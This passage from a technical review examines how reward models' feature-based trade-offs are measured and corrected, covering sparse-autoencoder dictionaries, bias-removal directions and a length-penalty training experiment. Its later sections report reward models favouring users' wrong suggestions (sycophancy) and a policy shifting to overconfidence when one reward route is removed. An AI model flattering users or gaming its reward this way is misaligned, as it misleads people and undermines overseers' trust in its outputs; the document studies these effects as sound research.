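where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences and $\lambda$ is the weight penalty. This would make $w$ a principal component. But expanding the logistic function gives $c = -\tfrac14$, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w = 0$. The derivation first centres the differences, which removes the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. That average is often the clearest sign of what annotators want.

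Principal components show how responses vary, whether or not annotators care. Their signs are arbitrary, so someone must check whether a "humour" direction rewards or penalizes jokes. The components also depend on how features are scaled, so increasing the scale of the length feature could make length the first component.

### Different dictionaries give different accounts

The trade-off that researchers read from a reward model can depend on which autoencoder dictionary they use. Take a response with $h = (1,1)$ and a head with $w = (1, 0.2)$. If one dictionary has an accuracy feature along $(1,0)$ and a warmth feature along $(0,1)$, they contribute 1.0 and 0.2 to the score, and accuracy appears to count five times as much as warmth. Another dictionary might have a single feature along $(0.71, 0.71)$ for answers that are both accurate and warm. This feature contributes the full score of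 1.2, so the second dictionary gives no ratio between accuracy and warmth. If the two attributes usually occur together, the second dictionary also needs fewer active features, so the autoencoder's training may favour it.

Even a different random seed changes which features a sparse autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other autoencoder (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Many of the unshared features still had clear descriptions, so another run might not find a feature even if it is interpretable.

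Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The stable ones carried most of the information needed to reconstruct GPT-2's activity and predict the next word. The unstable ones, as a group, still occupied much the same part of the representation in every run. For a reward model, the total contribution of a group of related features may therefore be more reliable than the coefficient of any one.

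However, the unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments. These have little effect on GPT-2's predictions, but formatting can strongly affect a reward model's scores, so unstable features may matter more in reward models.

Choosing the dictionary with the best benchmark score doesn't solve the problem. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the six general quality tests in SAEBench, a standard benchmark, and recommends abandoning two. At some settings, scores on those two fell as the autoencoders trained. On several other measures, which of four similar autoencoder designs scored best depended on the training seed.

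### Coefficients and controls

Regression coefficients are also subject to omitted-variable bias. Suppose formatting and concrete detail have true weights of 1 and 0.2, each per standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.6. A linear regression on both features recovers the true ratio of 5. Separate regressions give 1.12 for formatting and 0.80 for detail, a ratio of only 1.4. Movva and colleagues' main estimates control for length but not for the other features, so they could be biased in this way. The researchers also controlled for refusals when estimating the effect of one feature, the avoidance of sexual content in LMArena, and the effect remained.

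Adding controls can also change which effect is measured. Suppose a concrete detail raises the reward by 0.5 and the extra words it needs lower it by 0.1. Controlling for length gives 0.5, which is the effect of replacing padding with a detail. Without that control, the estimate is 0.4, which is the effect of adding a detail to an answer.

Even a well-controlled coefficient may not describe what annotators value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, though three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize it even on questions where it matters.

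### Reasoning quality or completeness?

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to track the quality of reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from GRPO training and trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's activity as it processed them. The features that best distinguished the two groups gave a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. The score was 0.005 when all 16,384 features were used.

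Several controls suggested that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete:

- A simple classifier that counted words and phrases, with no access to the model's activity, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions. Removing digits and answer-formatting words hardly changed this.
- Length, whether the solution closed its reasoning section and whether it put a final answer in a box gave an AUC of 0.70 between them. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.
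- An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, even after the researchers selected its 50 most different features (silhouette 0.02).

The last control shows that the separation depended on training the autoencoder on these solutions. Testing whether sorting them by reward mattered would require an autoencoder trained on similar solutions without the sorting. The evidence for completeness is suggestive, since the estimate of 0.70 had a spread of 0.20 and left part of the word classifier's success unexplained. A solution may also be unfinished because the reasoning went wrong. Still, labelling these features "good reasoning" would overstate what they measured, and a trade-off rate between reasoning and brevity based on them could be a rate between boxed answers and brevity.

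### Checking a decomposition

Changing a feature inside the reward model and recomputing the score tests whether the feature has the effect its coefficient implies. At the last layer this test is trivial because the formula already determines the result. At earlier layers the predicted effect can be badly wrong. *reward-lens* calculated how much each attention and feed-forward block contributed to the score, then measured the block's effect by swapping its activity between the preferred and rejected responses. The rank correlation between contributions and effects averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The experiment tested whole blocks rather than sparse features, but features in earlier layers also pass through later computations that can cancel or replace their effects.

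*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes such tests on a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The model also penalized web addresses heavily, but removing the five most important address features did not close the gap with answers without an address. Removing one feature left much of the penalty for repeated text in place because a second feature responded to punctuation after the repetition. It therefore makes sense to remove related features together as well as one at a time. The resulting scores should be compared with the score after reconstruction alone, since passing the activity through the autoencoder can itself change the score.

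Refitting the dictionary with several seeds and sizes shows whether a conclusion depends on one dictionary. Features won't always match one to one across dictionaries, so researchers can compare the total contribution of each group of related features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as an ordinary one.

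Checking the account against the results of controlled edits tests all of it, including the feature descriptions. Sun and colleagues used edits to find features that responded to Markdown formatting, comparing 500 pairs of responses with the same content. They then suppressed ten of these features, which made reward models more accurate when formatting favoured the wrong answer.

The same approach can test a trade-off rate. In the earlier example, model A's reward rose by 0.6 for a correct fact and by 0.2 for every 100 words, so a fact was worth 300 words. Suppose the labelled features account for 0.55 of the 0.6 but only 0.05 of the 0.2. The rate calculated from those features alone would be 1,100 words per fact, almost four times too high, because three quarters of the effect of length lies in unlabelled features or in the reconstruction error. Edits also allow comparisons between reward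 models whose dictionaries share no features, because every model can score the same two versions of a response.

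## Choosing and correcting the features

A developer who measures a reward model's trade-offs may find that the model lacks a feature it needs or responds to one it should ignore. To decide what to change, the developer needs a view on which features a reward model should have, and researchers disagree about that.

### Matching human concepts

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that the features a robot uses to learn rewards should match the concepts people use to evaluate things. A person who corrects a robot reacts to what they notice, such as the angle of a coffee mug or its distance from a laptop. The robot interprets the correction through its own features, so if these differ from the person's, it can learn the wrong reward. They want features that cover everything relevant to the task and nothing irrelevant, take people little effort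 to teach, and are easy to explain. They think it is unreasonable to expect such features to emerge by themselves.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) argues that a learner that ignores a person's concepts can draw systematically wrong conclusions about that person's values. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that people often value things they infer and never observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. An AI's model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to these things.

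A difficulty for this view is that features can match people's concepts and still lead to the wrong trade-off. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* measures the match as

$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum \big\|F^\top \phi_R - \phi_H\big\|^2 - c\,\dim(\phi_R),$$

where $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ are the robot's and the person's features, the sum runs over situations, $F$ is any linear transformation and $c$ is a penalty for each extra feature. In the accuracy-and-length example, suppose the person's features are accuracy and length, and the robot encodes length on a scale three times larger. $F$ can divide by three, so the stretched encoding gets the same perfect match as the original. But the stretched encoding still leads training to count length nine times as much as accuracy. Matching people's concepts makes the right trade-off possible to learn, but the data and the training method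 still determine whether the model learns it.

### Expecting models to converge

If large models all end up with similar features, the choice of base model should matter less over time. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that features are converging, even between vision and language models, because all these models represent the same world. They measured how much two models overlap in which items they place closest to a given item. The overlap between vision and language models rose as the language models improved, but reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence arises because larger networks inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this, the models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances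 between them.

Two sets of features can agree about which responses are neighbours and still lead to different trade-offs. If accuracy and length always rise together in a set of responses, stretching length multiplies every distance between responses by the same factor. Every response keeps the same neighbours, but the learned trade-off changes ninefold. The definition of alignment in *What Matters to You?* (2023) would not capture this difference either, because it is based on whether a person and a robot agree about which trajectories are more similar.

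The comparison of Llama and Gemma is also evidence against convergence, since the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, though this result comes from a single prompt. Even if all models converged on the same features, they could share a bias, such as one towards long answers.

### Treating relevance as a value judgement

In *What Matters and How It Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) divide a moral theory into a specification of which properties of the options matter in a given context and a specification of how to weigh them. Their subject is moral choice, but the same division applies to reward models. Two people might weigh warmth against accuracy identically in most conversations and still disagree about whether warmth matters at all when someone reports chest pain. On this view, choosing the features is already part of the evaluation, so the choice can't be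 neutral.

Research on reward-model bias involves judgements about what counts as quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that anyone who tries to remove a feature has judged it irrelevant to quality. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, say explicitly that a reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. Someone who valued caution more might put hedged correct answers first.

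Developers who want a reward to ignore an attribute may still have to keep its feature as a control, because leaving it out can cause omitted-variable bias.

### Teaching a missing feature

Ensembles, larger datasets, relabelled preference pairs and new rules for combining rubric criteria can all improve a reward without anyone choosing its features. Teaching the reward model a feature it lacks is more direct.

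In the example of the robot and the laptop, a person pushed the arm away, but the robot had no feature for distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues let the person teach that feature separately with "feature traces". The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature is weakest. The feature's value should fall along the way, so any two positions in a trace form an ordered pair. A trace of 21 positions gives 210 pairs, and ten such traces give 2,100. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the same kind of loss used to train reward models on preferences. A second loss term encourages the network to give all the traces the same high value at the start and the same low value at the end.

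The robot detects a missing feature by comparing the person's push with the most efficient push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person used much more effort than necessary, they were probably trying to change something the robot doesn't represent. After learning the new feature, the robot gives it a starting weight of zero and updates that weight using the original push.

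When one feature was missing, this method produced a reward that generalized better than one from a neural network trained directly on the robot's raw state and known features. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method did better most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. These comparisons cover only the learned reward, which the robot uses to plan its movements, so they don't show how a trained policy would behave.

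In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) learned a missing feature from preference comparisons alone. They started with four hand-written features for driving (lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance) and added one that a neural network learned from each participant's choices. The extra feature improved predictions of new choices by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 participants. For the remaining participant, the hand-written features already predicted choices more accurately than they did for anyone else.

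For one participant, the learned feature peaked when the car pointed straight down the road, but a hand-written feature already measured heading. That feature's weight no longer gave the full effect of heading on the reward, so a trade-off rate calculated from the original four weights would have been wrong. Katz and colleagues also found the best driving trajectories under the learned rewards, which differed between participants, but they didn't train a policy.

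### Asking about neglected features

Sometimes a robot has a feature but people have taught it little about the feature's weight. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee might carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to the distance from other people. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) aim preference questions at such neglected features.

The robot uses the demonstrations and a language model to sort its features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what it inferred from the demonstrations about the weights of well-taught features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare two trajectories, chosen to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. These trajectories usually differ in the neglected features, because the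 robot is most uncertain about those weights.

In simulations with one or two neglected features, this beat standard preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In a study with 12 people, the new starting assumptions significantly improved the learned reward, as did telling participants which feature to focus on, and the two worked especially well together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

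Focused questions have a drawback for learning trade-offs. If someone compares two trajectories only by their distance from a person, the answer doesn't show how much distance from the laptop they would give up for more distance from the person. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned with focused questions improved over the first few answers and then got worse. The robot became more certain about the neglected feature's weight but learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

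They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. The questions therefore changed which behaviour the reward selected, but again they trained no policy.

### Keeping several trade-offs open

Two sources of evidence may suggest different trade-offs between the same features. Suppose Alice asks her flight-booking assistant for the shortest flight. Her request suggests that an hour is as bad as $9, but her past bookings suggest that a dollar is as bad as nine hours. If the assistant averages the two sets of weights, an hour becomes as bad as a dollar, and the assistant books the five-hour flight, which is not the best choice under either set.

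Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the assistant instead give some probability to every trade-off rate between those of the two sources. Each of the four flights is then best under some reward the assistant considers possible, so it has a reason to ask before booking. If it only allowed for each weight coming from either source, it would consider just three rates, with an hour as bad as $9, $1 or 11 cents, and the two-hour flight would not be best at any of them.

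However, a system with too many open possibilities can't do much without asking. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also want most of the probability to stay on rewards that lead to a given behaviour when both sources recommend it. The system then asks fewer questions, but if both sources share a mistake, it may be too confident to discover the mistake.

Uncertainty about the trade-off also has to affect what the system does. If an assistant maximizes its average reward and never asks the user, only the average weights matter, and it may book the five-hour flight. A policy trained on the average of several reward models would have the same problem. The evidence for this approach comes from theory and a toy environment, so its effect on a trained language policy is unknown.

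### Removing formatting features

Sun and colleagues suppressed sparse-autoencoder features for Markdown in six reward models, then tested the models on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points, from 46.2% to 53.5%, when the incorrect answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when the correct answer had the better formatting, because formatting no longer gave that answer an advantage, and by only 1.0 point when both answers had the same formatting.

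The last figure helps check for unintended effects, since removing a preference for formatting shouldn't affect pairs with the same formatting. A reward model trained for the Tulu language models passed this check when Sun and colleagues removed features chosen for that model, but failed when they removed features chosen for a Skywork model.

| Answer with better formatting | Tulu model, unchanged | Features chosen for Tulu removed | Features chosen for Skywork removed |
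|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.9% | 86.4% | 54.2% |
| Neither | 73.8% | 73.6% | 63.4% |
| Incorrect answer | 33.9% | 44.2% | 62.3% |

The Skywork features almost doubled accuracy in the bottom row but lowered it by ten points in the middle row, which means that the Tulu model had also been using them for something else. Sun and colleagues suggest that they helped it judge clarity or structure.

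A cruder method, subtracting the average difference in activity between formatted and plain responses, did even more damage. The Skywork model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% when the incorrect answer was better formatted, but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% when the correct one was, because the model now strongly favoured plain text instead of formatting. All these results come from reward scores on fixed pairs of responses, so they don't show what a policy trained on the corrected models would write.

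### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues use a simpler method, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. To correct a length bias, they take the average activity in a reward model's last layer for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. They then remove the part of each response's representation $h$ that lies along $p$. For a linear head with weights $w$, the new reward is

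$$r' = w\cdot\big(h-(p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h,$$

leaving aside the constant. Removing the direction is therefore equivalent to changing the weights, and it can affect any attribute that the direction contains.

Suppose the features are useful detail, padding and warmth, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.4. If the verbose answers contain 3 more units of detail and 4 more of padding, then $p = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the corrected weights are 0.2, −0.15 and 0.4. The correction stops verbose answers from gaining reward for their length, as intended, but it also reduces the value of a unit of detail from 1.25 units of warmth to 0.5.

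The method worked well for some biases. Four of the five reward models tested penalized verbose answers, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for length. One Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. The correction raised these figures to 81.9% and 75.5%. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the hedging direction almost eliminated this penalty. With the length, hedging and other corrections combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

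Removing the hedging direction also weakened a preference the researchers wanted to keep. On mathematics questions it could answer, the Llama-based Skywork model had always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one, but after the removal it did so only 59.9% of the time. A similar correction for stated confidence reduced the correlation between that model's preferred confidence level and its correctness from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of the confidence component left the correlation unchanged, so the strength of a correction needs tuning for each model.

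Sycophancy was harder to remove. All five models often preferred a user's wrong suggestion to the right answer, even on questions they could otherwise answer, at average rates of 24% to 63%. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but usually reduced useful agreement too. On mathematics questions that the Allen Institute model got wrong by itself, the removal lowered its acceptance of a user's correct suggestion from 96.3% to 27.6%. Its agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

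The models also favoured or penalized text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.37 in one case. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction could correct this. Their evidence is mixed, because after they removed one direction, a simple classifier could barely detect the style in four of the five models.

The researchers also used the length-corrected models to choose the best of 64 responses to mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from one old and much weaker reward model. The test shows the correction can change which responses a system selects, but they did not train a policy.

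### Effects on a trained policy

The clearest evidence about policies comes from a simpler correction, a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
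| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, training did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues interpret them as "reward bias substitution", in which the policy loses one way to get a high score and relies more on another. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the drop in factual accuracy. Shorter answers could also have caused it by leaving out reasoning or facts that the policy needed.

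A simple model shows why the side effects of a correction depend on the policy. If attributes are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, training on a linear reward shifts their averages by $\Sigma w/\lambda$ at the KL-penalized optimum. Removing the weight on length, $w_\ell$, therefore changes average confidence by

$$-\frac{w_\ell\,\operatorname{Cov}(\text{confidence},\text{length})}{\lambda}.$$

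With $w_\ell = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a covariance of −0.3, which might arise if hedging makes answers longer, raises confidence by 0.6. A covariance of zero leaves confidence unchanged.

A benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses contains no information about this covariance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such benchmark, even one that uses the true reward, can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another bias or removes something valuable. They also prove that developers can distinguish these outcomes by comparing policies optimized on the original and corrected rewards, if they can measure the true reward and every irrelevant attribute that might change.

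A survey of 30 published papers on correcting biases found that none reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects. It recommends testing a correction on at least two starting policies, using either best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.
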